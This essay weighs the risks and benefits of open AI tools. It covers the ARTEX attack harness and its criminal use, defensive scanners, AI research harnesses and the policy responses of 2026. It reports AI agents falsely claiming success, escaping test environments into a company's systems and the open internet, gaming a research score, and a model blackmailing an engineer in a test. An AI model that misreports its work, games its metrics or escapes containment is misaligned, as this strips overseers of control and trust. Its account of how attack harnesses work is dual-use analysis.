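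Accounts differ on how many customer environments attackers accessed in an October attack on customers of the software company ConnectWise. Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* says the attack enabled access to more than 2,250. The FBI statement in Yeni Şafak's *FBI warns hackers use AI-powered ARTEX framework to automate attacks* says only that the attackers tried to log in to that many. The security firm Huntress identified at least 162 compromised environments, about 7% of that number.

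Vapor Panda's known success rate was also low, at under 5%. An attacker can tolerate that because failed attempts cost little and there are always more targets. Infosecurity Magazine's *ARTEX Offensive AI Tool Activity Far Exceeds Reported Campaigns* says Check Point found people running large attacks for a few hundred dollars, although the agents still failed often and sometimes falsely reported success. A hospital can't tolerate frequent failures in its defenses, since one successful break-in may be enough to shut it down.

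People differed in how much they supervised the agents. In *ARTEX explained*, Shivam describes a theft of more than 300 certificates for signing iPhone apps, in which the operator mostly checked progress and adjusted priorities. Vapor Panda's operator made the key decisions personally. Google's researchers judged the attacks they had seen to be unsophisticated but effective.

The release gave little advance warning of attacks. On 7 October, the security company CrowdStrike published the first report of an attack with ARTEX, and the FBI published its notice on 13 November. If attackers started in August, they had between five and ten weeks before the first report. Misuse (M) again came before defenders knew about it (K). The general capability was already known, because Anthropic had described GTG-1002's campaign almost a year earlier. ARTEX made a similar capability available to people without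 state backing.

### Would the attackers have managed without it?

ARTEX had several open competitors, including HexStrike, CyberStrikeAI and PentAGI. If Autumn-27 had kept ARTEX private, some of these attackers would have used one of those instead, so it would be wrong to blame the release for all the damage.

But attackers and testers preferred ARTEX. On 23 November, the Shadowserver Foundation, a nonprofit that scans the internet, found more than 4,200 servers running tools of this kind. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *CyberStrikeAI Creator Shuts Down Open-Source AI Offensive Framework*, 87% ran ARTEX and 6% ran CyberStrikeAI. Not all of the servers belonged to criminals. The figures suggest that ARTEX was easier to use, more effective or simply better known than the alternatives. Measuring how much ARTEX added would require a test in which people with the same skills attack the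 same targets with different tools, and no one has published one.

Autumn-27 denied any part in the attacks and removed the code on 8 October, but people had already made more than 12,000 copies. In early November, the scanning company Censys still found 1,465 ARTEX control panels open to the internet, and Check Point found 1,608. Shadowserver's figures imply about 3,650 servers later that month. The three organisations count differently, so the figures don't prove that use was growing, but nothing in them suggests that closing the project reduced it.

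CyberStrikeAI's owner, ThreatBook, withdrew the open version on 26 November because of misuse. It still offers closed versions of both tools to companies whose identity it has verified. This is a form of staged release, except that everyone has already had a chance to copy the code. The withdrawal also removes a free competitor to ThreatBook's own product.

Restricting the best closed models, as OpenAI does through Daybreak, would not have stopped most of this activity. ARTEX works with whichever model the user connects. The FBI found that attackers mostly chose DeepSeek's Flash models, which are cheap, capable enough, and had no obvious tendency to refuse when the user described the work as penetration testing.

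### What defenders get from the same tools

Defenders can run these programs too. A researcher was testing an AI agent with ARTEX when the agent escaped from its test environment and broke into an internal sales application at WorkOS, a company that makes tools for software developers. The researcher reported the break-in and deleted the data. WorkOS fixed the weaknesses and began using ARTEX to test its own systems.

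Tests with open tools are cheap. Help Net Security's *Open-source AI pentesting tools are getting uncomfortably good* (2026) reports a lab trial of three of them. A scan with BugTrace-AI, which points out likely flaws without attacking them, cost a few dollars. A run with Shannon, which proves each flaw by exploiting it, cost about $8 to $10. One person ran the trial, partly on deliberately vulnerable applications, so it is weak evidence of how the tools would do on well-protected software. But a small charity that could never afford a professional test could afford to run one of these every week.

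Some designs favour defenders. Shannon, for example, reads an application's source code while attacking the running program. The owner of a private application has that code, but an outside attacker usually doesn't. The advantage disappears for open-source software, where everyone can read the code.

Current attack harnesses also send bursts of requests and leave traces that an alert security team can notice. Microsoft reports that decoy systems reduced the attack traffic that reached real ones. These advantages for defenders may not last, since Google's researchers expect stealthier attacks without human involvement within three to six months.

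### DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA, the American military's research agency, paid for a more direct test of what open tools can do for defenders. In its AI Cyber Challenge, teams built systems that find and repair flaws in widely used open-source software without human help. In August 2025, the seven finalists competed on code to which the organisers had added artificial flaws. Together, the systems found 54 of these and repaired 43. They also found 18 real flaws and produced fixes for 11 of them. The average task cost about $152.

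A system that reports a flaw with a working repair is much more useful to a maintainer than one that only sends a warning. It is less useful to attackers than to maintainers, because attackers have no use for the repair, although they could run the part that finds flaws.

The finalists published their systems for anyone to use, but *OSS-CRS* (2026) reports that all seven remained largely unusable outside the teams that built them because they depended on cloud infrastructure that had existed only for the competition. After engineers adapted the winning system to run elsewhere, it found ten previously unknown bugs in eight open-source projects.

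This is a much slower start than ARTEX had, partly because the teams built their systems to win a contest, while Autumn-27 built ARTEX for other people to install. Defenders also have a harder job, because an attacker can try a tool on a thousand organisations and keep the few results that work, whereas a maintainer needs it to work on one particular project without breaking anything. An open defensive tool may therefore need months of further work, and money to pay for it, before it helps anybody.

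The public record also makes attack tools look more important than they are. News outlets report stolen databases, but nobody reports an attack that failed because a small company had scanned its website the week before. Comparing the number of known attacks with the number of known repairs would therefore underestimate how much defenders gain, and there is no good way to correct for this.

### What happened when people published exploits

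Security researchers argued about whether to publish exploits long before language models existed. Many have published them to prove that a flaw is real or to force a company to fix it.

*Prioritization to Prediction* (2018), by the security company Kenna and the Cyentia Institute, found that attackers were seven times as likely to exploit a flaw if exploit code for it existed. That figure doesn't isolate the effect of publication, because researchers tend to write exploits for serious flaws in popular software, which attackers would prefer anyway, and some published code copies attacks that have already happened.

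Disclosing a flaw can also bring a surge in attacks even if nobody publishes an exploit. In *Before We Knew It*, Bilge and Dumitraș (2012) used records from 11 million computers to study attacks on flaws that weren't yet public. After disclosure, the number of attacks rose by a factor of up to 100,000. Before that, attackers had been using the flaws in secret for an average of 312 days. Secrecy had protected most people from mass attacks but left a few targeted victims with no defence.

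Disclosure also leads companies to release fixes sooner. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010) found that disclosure made a company nearly two and a half times as likely to release a fix at any given moment. If a company had a 10% chance of releasing a fix in a given week, disclosure would raise that to about 25% and cut the average wait from ten weeks to four.

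This benefit applies much less to harnesses. An exploit concerns one flaw in one product, so publishing it puts pressure on one company, and a single fix protects everyone who installs it. ARTEX attacks whatever weaknesses it finds, including old employee portals, forgotten test systems and leaked passwords, so its release put no particular company under pressure and no one could release a fix. The closest equivalent would be for thousands of organisations to fix the weaknesses in their own systems.

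### From finding a flaw to installing a fix

After finding a flaw, an attacker only needs a way to exploit it, while a defender has to confirm that it is real, write a fix that breaks nothing else, and persuade the software's maintainers to accept it. Then every user has to install the new version. AI speeds up the search for flaws a great deal, and DARPA's contest suggests that it can speed up writing fixes too. It has sped up installation much less, since a hospital may have to take a machine out of service to install a fix, and a factory may have to wait for its yearly shutdown.

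Verizon's *2024 Data Breach Investigations Report* found that organisations took about 55 days to fix half of the flaws that attackers were known to be exploiting, counting from when a fix became available. About 8% were still unfixed after a year.

We can use the 55 days to estimate how much a faster attack tool matters. Suppose that attackers begin t days after the fix comes out, and that half of the remaining vulnerable systems install it every h days. The average time for which a system is vulnerable while attackers are active is then

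average exposure = (h / ln 2) × 0.5^(t/h)

The table uses invented starting dates for the attackers.

| Attackers begin after (t) | Half of remaining systems fixed every (h) | Average exposure |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 55 days | 54 days |
| 3 days | 55 days | 76 days |
| 3 days | 27.5 days | 37 days |

A tool that lets attackers start 27 days earlier adds 22 days of exposure. Installing fixes twice as fast would more than offset that increase. Finding more flaws would not reduce exposure in this model, and would leave administrators with more fixes to install.

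The model underestimates how many systems stay vulnerable, because it assumes that organisations install fixes at a steady rate. With that assumption, only 1% of systems would remain vulnerable after a year, whereas Verizon found 8%. Verizon also found that most organisations hardly start installing fixes until a month has passed, so an attacker who begins on day 3 would find almost everyone still vulnerable.

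Leaked passwords are a simpler case of the same problem. The security company GitGuardian looks for passwords and access keys that programmers have accidentally published in their code. Of the valid ones it found in 2022, about 64% still worked four years later. Changing a key needs no new software and often takes minutes. The owners who hadn't done so didn't know about the leak, didn't think it mattered, or were afraid of breaking something. A better search tool would help only the owners who didn't know.

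Open attack harnesses therefore probably help attackers more than defenders at first, especially against organisations with few security staff. That could change in defenders' favour over a few years if testing becomes routine and fixes install automatically. Anyone who publishes such a tool now is counting on that improvement, while other people bear the risk in the meantime.

### Is safety research mostly writing?

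The other contest is between alignment research and capabilities research, which aims to make models stronger. AtillaYasar's claim that reading and writing tools favour alignment depends on how different the two kinds of work are.

*(draft) Cyborg software should be open (?)* offers one piece of evidence about capabilities research, a podcast in which Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken described AI research as very empirical. But Bricken was working at Anthropic on mechanistic interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, which many people count as alignment research. The draft concedes that interpretability looks more like general AI research, but one of its two sources on capabilities research was still partly an alignment researcher.

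Alignment work involves a lot of code, and even more since 2024. Researchers now deliberately train faults into models to see whether tests catch them, build software that monitors agents, and run thousands of automated conversations to look for bad behaviour.

*How AI Is Transforming Work at Anthropic* (2025) gives some idea of who uses coding agents inside an AI company. The 132 engineers and researchers who answered Anthropic's survey said they used Claude for about 60% of their work and that it made them about 50% more productive. Usage records showed that the team that trains new models used Claude Code mainly to build new features, often to run extra experiments. The alignment and safety team used the same harness more than most other teams did for building visual displays, often to look at data.

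The productivity figure reflects only what people believed. In a METR trial in early 2025, 16 experienced programmers thought AI had made them 20% faster, but it had made them 19% slower. The tools have improved a lot since then, so the slowdown is probably out of date. But the trial still shows how badly people can misjudge their own speed, and AtillaYasar could be similarly mistaken in feeling that the writing tool helps alignment work.

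Some safety work is still mostly reading and writing, such as drafting laws, writing arguments about how an AI might deceive its developers, and trying to explain the risks to officials. A better reading tool could help the people doing this work without doing much for someone tuning a training run. AtillaYasar's distinction therefore holds for these jobs, but no longer for alignment research as a whole.

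### Harnesses that run AI experiments

In March 2026, Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, published a small open harness called autoresearch. It lets a coding agent improve the training of a language model without supervision:

1. The agent reads a page of instructions that a person has written.
2. It changes the program that trains a small model.
3. The program runs for five minutes on a single graphics chip.
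4. The harness measures how well the new model predicts text it has not seen.
5. If the result is better, the agent keeps the change. Otherwise, it goes back to the previous version and tries something else.

This allows about 12 experiments an hour, or roughly 100 a night. Karpathy let it run for about two days, and it completed about 700 experiments. About 20 of the changes also worked on a larger model. Together, they cut the time to train a model as good as GPT-2 by 11%, from 2.02 hours to 1.80. GPT-2 is a small model from 2019, so this doesn't show that the same changes would help a model thousands of times larger. But the method is capabilities research, and anyone with one good chip can now do it.

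Anthropic used a similar approach for safety in *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026). It gave nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 a place to run code, a forum for sharing findings, and a server that scored their results. The copies worked on weak-to-strong supervision, in which a weaker model teaches a stronger one. Researchers study this because people may one day have to supervise AI more capable than they are.

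The score was the performance gap recovered:

PGR = (student's score − weak teacher's score) / (strong model's best score − weak teacher's score)

Suppose the teacher gets 60% on a test and the strong model could reach 80% if it learned from perfect answers. If it reaches 75% after learning from the weak teacher, it has gained 15 of the 20 points between them, so the PGR is 0.75. A PGR of 1 would mean that the strong model reached 80% despite the teacher's mistakes.

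Two human researchers spent seven days on the problem and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 after about 800 hours of combined work, which cost roughly $18,000. The agents' best method scored 0.94 on new mathematics problems but 0.47 on programming. When Anthropic tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with the company's normal training system, it made no statistically significant difference.

The agents also cheated. On the mathematics problems, one noticed that the most common answer was usually right and told the strong model to choose it, bypassing the teacher the agent was supposed to be studying. On a programming task, another ran the code to find the right answers. People noticed these tricks, but agents working on a harder problem might find some that nobody notices.

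Apart from scale, the important difference between the two experiments is the measure used to score results. Either harness could do the other's kind of work with a different measure and different instructions, so the design of an open harness for AI research doesn't favour safety or capabilities.

In practice, an open tool may still help capabilities research more than safety research. How well a model predicts text is easy to measure and hard to fake, and a better score usually means a more capable model. Safety has few measures like this. Anthropic chose to work on weak-to-strong supervision partly because it has a clear score, and acknowledged that most alignment problems don't. Nobody can measure whether a model would stay honest once it no longer needed people, so an agent can't be left to improve that overnight the way it could improve a score.

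The largest AI companies gain least from an open research harness, because they can build their own and have far more chips to run it on. Universities, small companies and independent safety researchers gain more. Releasing the harness is therefore less likely to speed up the strongest models directly, although a small group may discover a technique that a large company then adopts, much as OpenAI trained o1 to use step-by-step reasoning.

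### How far a tool must favour safety

AtillaYasar wanted the benefit to favour alignment "overwhelmingly" before publishing. A rough calculation can show whether that standard makes sense. Suppose a tool speeds up safety research by a fraction a and capabilities research by a fraction b. By the time AI reaches some dangerous level, the amount of finished safety research will have changed by a factor of

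(1 + a) / (1 + b)

Only the speedup in each field matters here, not the number of people in it. The table assumes that dangerous AI would otherwise arrive in ten years, and all its speeds are invented.

| Tool | Safety research | Capabilities research | Safety research finished in time | Arrival of dangerous AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing tool | 10% faster | 2% faster | 8% more | 9.8 years |
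| General harness | 30% faster | 30% faster | No change | 7.7 years |
| AI research harness | 20% faster | 40% faster | 14% less | 7.1 years |

Laws, elections and international agreements take years whatever tools researchers use. In the second row, safety researchers lose nothing, while governments lose more than two years. This is a good reason to ask that a tool help safety clearly more than capabilities, although a slight advantage would be enough if only research mattered. The more someone relies on institutions, as AtillaYasar does, the larger the advantage they should ask for.

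The table also assumes that everyone in both fields adopts the tool at once and would otherwise never have had anything like it. One programmer's release would have a much smaller effect, in either direction. The calculation also treats all safety research as equally useful, although the part a tool speeds up may not be the part that matters most.

### Which tools are safest to publish?

A writing tool that a person steers gives attackers little. Google found that criminals and spies mostly use language models as other people do, for research and solving technical problems, and a chat window is good enough for that. It also found that propagandists had achieved no breakthrough in their campaigns with the articles and other material they asked its models to produce. AtillaYasar's claim is most convincing for this kind of tool, although the tool's benefit to safety research is also unmeasured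 and may be small.

General harnesses are harder to judge because people use them for all kinds of work. The attacker in the South Korean bank thefts combined ARTEX with Claude Code. Google saw other groups experimenting with OpenClaw on vulnerable test systems, and with an add-on for Claude Code that contained records of more than 85,000 old security flaws. A few files can thus turn a harmless coding assistant into a specialist in security flaws. Refusing to publish another general harness would do little to prevent this, since good ones are already free, but the developer can still decide whether to publish the add-ons.

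Harnesses built for attack are the most dangerous to publish, though how dangerous they are depends partly on their design. ARTEX gives its agents limits on which targets they may attack, but CERT-EU noted that nothing in the program enforces them. Xalgorix, another open testing tool, blocks any action against a computer that isn't on the list the user entered, as Help Net Security's *Xalgorix* (2026) explains. Such a block could prevent accidents like the one at WorkOS, but it won't stop a criminal, who can enter any target or delete the check from the code.

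Xalgorix also has a second agent that must reproduce each flaw before the program reports it as confirmed. This spares defenders many false alarms, but attackers benefit just as much. Xalgorix's founder, Krishna Kumar, says that Claude Opus 5.5 gives the best results and that weaker models lose track during long runs. So for now, a user who wants the best performance has to go through Anthropic, which can watch for misuse.

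Kumar has tested Xalgorix but has no plans yet to publish the results. So outsiders get a working attack tool without learning how well it works, which is nearly the opposite of what Christiano recommended. A developer who wants to inform the public could publish the scores first and then release a version that finds and repairs flaws but doesn't exploit them.

In harnesses for AI research, the scores may be more useful than the program. Agents can already improve anything that has a fast and reliable measure, but most safety problems lack one. A developer who publishes good tests of honesty or obedience with the harness would give safety researchers something they can't easily get elsewhere. But companies could train their models to pass those tests, so the developer would have to keep some tests private.

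## Whether knowledge leads to caution or to a race

AtillaYasar expected people who know what models can do to make better policy. For that to happen, they have to see a capability, revise their beliefs, and act on them in a way that makes the world safer. Suppose 1,000 officials learn about a new capability, half of them change their minds, and a fifth of those act. If 70 of those 100 write safety rules and 30 fund an effort to beat a rival country, 40 more officials are working on safety than on the race. Telling twice as many officials would double the gap between the two groups, whichever one is larger. And if Leake is right that one builder can outweigh many cautious people, even a 70 to 30 split in favor of caution may not be enough to make the world safer.

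### What experts expected

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record of predicting events). Its surveys give a rough measure of discourse lag among people who follow AI closely. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, it asked them how long the best 80% time horizon would be by the end of the year. This is METR's time horizon with a required success rate of 80% instead of 50%, so the figures are lower.

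The record was 1.5 hours when the Forecasting Research Institute opened the survey reported in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. On 8 May, while people were still answering, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview.

The horizon would have to double about every seven months to get from 1.5 hours to 3.4 hours by the end of December. At that pace, it would have passed 3 hours and 6 minutes in early December, so METR's result came almost seven months early. This is only one result on one benchmark, but it is a fair estimate of how far behind the experts were.

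A better interface would not have helped the surveyed experts much. METR tests models in fairly simple harnesses, and most of the panel presumably couldn't use Mythos Preview with any tool because Anthropic restricted access. The model already existed when the survey opened, but the experts had no published measurement of it.

The institute had recorded a larger forecasting error a few months earlier. In a late 2025 survey, the median expert expected the best score on a set of hard programming problems to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the institute judged that the median expert was "substantially underestimating" progress, and noted that experts' forecasts had also been too low on three earlier benchmarks.

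A reader pointed out that 33% meant 5 problems out of 15. The best earlier models had solved one each, but together they had solved three. GPT-5.2 therefore added only two problems to what AI could already solve, which is much less surprising than five years of expected progress in a few weeks.

Experts raised their longer-term expectations only slightly. The institute asked the same people twice, nine months apart, how important AI would be by 2040, on a scale where electricity is level 8 and the rise of humans is level 10. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06. About 15% of participants moved up by more than one level, but 11% moved down by as much. OpenClaw and several stronger models became famous between the two surveys, so no single open tool can have changed these experts' views much.

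People who expect faster AI progress also don't necessarily fear AI more. Experts expected faster progress than the public did, but 57.5% of experts thought AI would be good for the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 42% of the public.

### What changes people's minds

The available experiments give little reason to think that information alone changes policy. In an experiment with 2,440 Americans, Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang told separate groups that AI able to replace many workers would arrive in 2026, 2030 or 2060, and told a control group nothing. UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025) reports that the warnings taken together made people more concerned about unemployment but did not change which policies they supported, and that the earlier dates generally caused no more concern than the later ones. ScienceBlog's *Warnings About AI Taking Jobs Fall on Deaf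 Ears* dates the experiment to March 2024, so participants may have found 2026 too soon to believe. A warning about jobs may also work differently from one about hacking or extinction.

Specialists are no easier to persuade with a short text. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, a 2025 survey of AI experts, asked participants to rate their agreement with various statements before and after a brief reading. None of the readings changed their beliefs significantly.

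In *Shaping Opinion* (2026), about 38% of people who watched AI models debate each other changed their answer about how society should govern AI. Total support for strict limits stayed the same, because as many people switched to that view as gave it up. Those who gave it up often favoured education or leaving AI alone instead.

While those participants read or watched something, some officials have tried dangerous systems themselves. In April 2026, researchers funded by the Department of Homeland Security let members of Congress question models that had lost their safety training. The House Committee on Homeland Security's *House Lawmakers Get a Chilling Demo of ‘Jailbroken’ AI* (2026) reproduces Politico's report of the session. Andrew Garbarino, the committee's chair, asked a model how to kidnap a member of Congress and got an answer in under three seconds. Another member called it "really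 scary".

CivAI, a nonprofit that gives such demonstrations, considers its evidence incontrovertible because people can interact with it themselves. *The AI Safety Demo That Caused Alarm in Washington* describes an app that its makers kept from the public but showed to about two dozen Washington offices. Senior staff at one congressional office, who had met a large AI company's lobbyists two weeks earlier, were shocked when the app gave them detailed instructions for making a biological threat. Pluribus News' *AI safety nonprofit demos dangers for lawmakers* reports that California legislator Josh Lowenthal called a CivAI presentation "a wake-up call for policymakers".

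These accounts suggest that trying a system can overcome doubts that remain after a briefing. But they come from the organisers and from officials who chose to attend, and none compares the officials' beliefs before and after or reports what they did next. They also weaken the case for publishing a tool, because the officials learned about the danger while the app stayed private. Openness still made the congressional session easier to arrange, since most of the systems were "readily off-the-shelf", according to Representative Andy Ogles, who was worried by how easy they were to get.

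Reports can also make an impression. *Congress asks better questions* describes a congressional hearing at which Representative Neal Dunn asked about an Anthropic test in which Claude had tried to blackmail an engineer. When Jack Clark tried to reassure him, Dunn replied that he was not sure he felt a lot better. Reports are especially effective when readers can check them. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic disclosed that unreleased Claude models had found a new way to attack the mathematics behind recent encryption standards. The attack needs an impractical amount of computing power, but cryptographers, who could judge the mathematics without using the models, took it seriously enough to form an emergency review group.

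Regular use of AI may even reassure people, since someone who uses an agent every day to sort email mostly sees it being useful. In the public sample of *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), those who used generative AI more were less likely to think that AI with feelings or experiences would be dangerous to humanity. This is a correlation about a hypothetical kind of AI, and people who already like the technology probably use it more.

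Employees of AI companies use the strongest models, and many have become more worried. Many at OpenAI and Anthropic believe that their companies can no longer safely release their most powerful internal models, according to Axios reporting reproduced in Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026). But these employees also see test results and incident reports that ordinary users don't, so their worry may not come from using the models.

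No experiment seems to have compared using a tool with reading about it. A good one would randomly assign officials to try an agent, watch somebody else use it, or read the results, then check several months later what they had done in response.

### What the public already thinks

By autumn 2026, most Americans already wanted more caution. In a late September poll of 2,140 adults, 64% thought AI was developing too fast and 8% too slowly, with a margin of error of 2.9 points (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Among Democrats, 76% thought it was too fast, as did 54% of Republicans. About eight in ten adults said it was very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly under half said the same about competing with China (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). A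 CBS News poll that month, *Will AI harm humans?*, found that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it.

People's own experience with AI seems to influence their broader views of it less than one might expect. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* describes an October poll for ABC News and The Washington Post in which half of Americans said AI was good for them personally, but only 42% said it was good for society. A third saw a high risk of human extinction, and 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking secure systems.

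These polls can't show what caused the concern, much of which predates the agents of 2026. Surveys by the Sentience Institute found that Americans were significantly more concerned in 2023 than in 2021, and that 63% supported a ban on general AI smarter than humans. *Public opinion on AI safety* reports that the median respondent in 2023 expected AI with general intelligence within two years, far sooner than most experts did. So people can favour strict rules without accurately understanding what models can do.

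This is a problem for AtillaYasar's argument, because a new tool would mostly alert the public to something it already worries about. People could still learn from it which dangers are real. But the harder problem in 2026 was turning concern into action. In Labow's poll, 39% trusted neither political party to handle AI well.

### What happened after ChatGPT

ChatGPT is the best-known case of an interface revealing what models could do. On 30 November 2022, OpenAI released a free chat interface to a model from its GPT-3.5 series, which it had trained further for conversation. Developers could already use similar models through OpenAI's API, so many people were discovering abilities that had existed for months. But OpenAI published neither the code nor the model, so ChatGPT is evidence about the effect of making a tool free and easy to use, which an open-source release may or may not do.

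There is good evidence that officials' views changed. Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, surveyed 524 local elected officials in spring 2022 and 504 a year later. Support for government regulation of AI rose from 56% to 74% overall and from 43% to 68% among Republicans. The share who expected AI's overall effect to be negative rose from 35% to 55%.

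Legislators also introduced more AI bills. The number in Congress rose from 88 to 181, and state legislators introduced 191 in 2023, up from about 35 the year before. Congress passed no comprehensive AI law. Only 14 of the 191 state bills became law, and many of those dealt with narrow subjects such as police use of AI or faked political advertisements.

Hatz and colleagues can't rule out other causes, since GPT-4 and several image generators also appeared between the two surveys. More than half of the officials felt too poorly informed to make decisions about AI, so ChatGPT seems to have changed their preferences more than it improved their knowledge.

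ChatGPT also seems to have started a race. Humanist Perspectives (2023) points to its 100 million users in just over two months and to the rival products that followed. OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, Google opened its chatbot Bard a week later, and Meta released Llama 2 in July. These dates are weak evidence that ChatGPT prompted the releases, especially that of GPT-4, which had finished training in August 2022, before ChatGPT existed. The evidence is better for Google, whose management declared a "code red" within weeks of ChatGPT's launch, as The New York Times reported at the time. ChatGPT therefore clearly hurried some releases, but its effect on how soon companies trained stronger models is harder to measure.

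The companies also moved faster than governments. Bard opened to the public 111 days after ChatGPT did, while President Biden's executive order on AI came eleven months after ChatGPT. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the investment in chips and staff that competition encourages is hard to undo. If a new tool has a similar effect, companies are likely to start racing before governments make rules, though a writing tool like AtillaYasar's would probably have done little to prompt either.

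### The reactions of 2026

In July 2026, more than a thousand employees of AI companies signed a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the technical and legal tools for slowing automated AI development if necessary. They argued that competition prevents any company or country from slowing down alone.

John Schulman, who signed the statement, said it helps create common knowledge, which means that people know something, know that others know it, and know that the others know that they know. This matters because a company that would slow down only if its rivals did too has to know that they are worried and that they expect it to respond. A private demonstration informs the people who see it but does not create common knowledge among companies. A public tool might, but a statement or an essay can too.

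The table lists the main steps towards caution and what came shortly before each of them.

| Date in 2026 | Step | What came before |
|---|---|---|
| July | Employees sign *Pacing the Frontier* | Companies' belief that they may be close to automating AI research |
| August | OpenAI pauses frontier training | A model's escape from its test environment |
| 12 September | Dario Amodei publishes "We Must Pace the Frontier", and rival companies agree | An Anthropic researcher's resignation and public warning |
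| 20 September | OpenAI pauses training again | A research model's unauthorised access to the internet |
| 29 September | AI companies sign a voluntary accord at the White House | The companies' calls for a slower pace |
| 30 November | Anthropic announces a delay in training its next model | No incident, according to Amodei |

Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, connects the August pause directly to the escape. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that in September the four biggest AI companies all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, list obstacles to acting on this agreement, including competition at home and abroad, the pursuit of profit, and opposition from Trump.

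OpenAI's second pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The company had its own agents try to break out of their test environments, repaired the flaws they found, and resumed training on 1 October. It announced this only on 23 October. METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had separately found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI told them it had repaired the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

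Anthropic's delay is longer. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that the company postponed the first and most expensive stage of training its next flagship model from November to January. It also moved dozens of engineers from capabilities to safety and security work, and more than 100 other employees will follow. Smaller experiments continue, so the delay will set progress back by less than six weeks.

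These steps are real but small. OpenAI's two pauses lasted about 25 days in total. If the best models gain 15 points a year on Epoch AI's capabilities index, stopping all progress for 25 days would reduce that gain by about one point, and OpenAI stopped only some of its work. It also released GPT-6 Astra between the pauses.

Investors did not turn away from AI either. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion on 19 November in the largest stock market launch in history. Its shares rose 16% on the day Amodei announced the delay, according to UA.News' *六周的暂停期与“上限”限制*, a longer Chinese version of the article. The rise suggests that a chief executive's warnings need not frighten away investors, but it doesn't show that investors liked the delay, because a broker had also recommended the shares that day and they had joined a major index.

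The government had access to the same warnings and mostly reached a different conclusion. Trump called warnings about AI a "hoax" and opposed slowing down because he feared that China would gain an advantage. Someone who believes that AI is extremely powerful can also make the argument about China, since more powerful AI would give China a bigger advantage. Better evidence of what models can do might therefore strengthen Trump's opposition to slowing down. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science council, objected that Amodei's proposed rules would impose fixed costs that only large companies could absorb.

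Ya Libnan notes that eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, there were no new laws and no real enforcement. Amodei's second essay, on 30 November, therefore asked Congress for mandatory risk assessments, independent audits, and a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a new model to develop the next one. A law would also solve a problem that more knowledge can't, which is that competitors who agree among themselves to slow down may be breaking antitrust laws. UA.News reports that OpenAI asked lawmakers whether such an agreement would be legal.

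None of the steps in the table followed the release of an open-source tool. Open tools did lead to official action in 2026, but only on how people used particular programs. China restricted OpenClaw in banks and state bodies, and the FBI warned organisations about ARTEX. The incidents inside AI companies, by contrast, led to proposals to slow AI development itself.

Open tools may have helped indirectly, because people who had seen OpenClaw at work could more easily imagine an agent escaping from a test. But the most alarming evidence of 2026 came from unreleased models, whose capabilities outside programmers could not have revealed with any tool.
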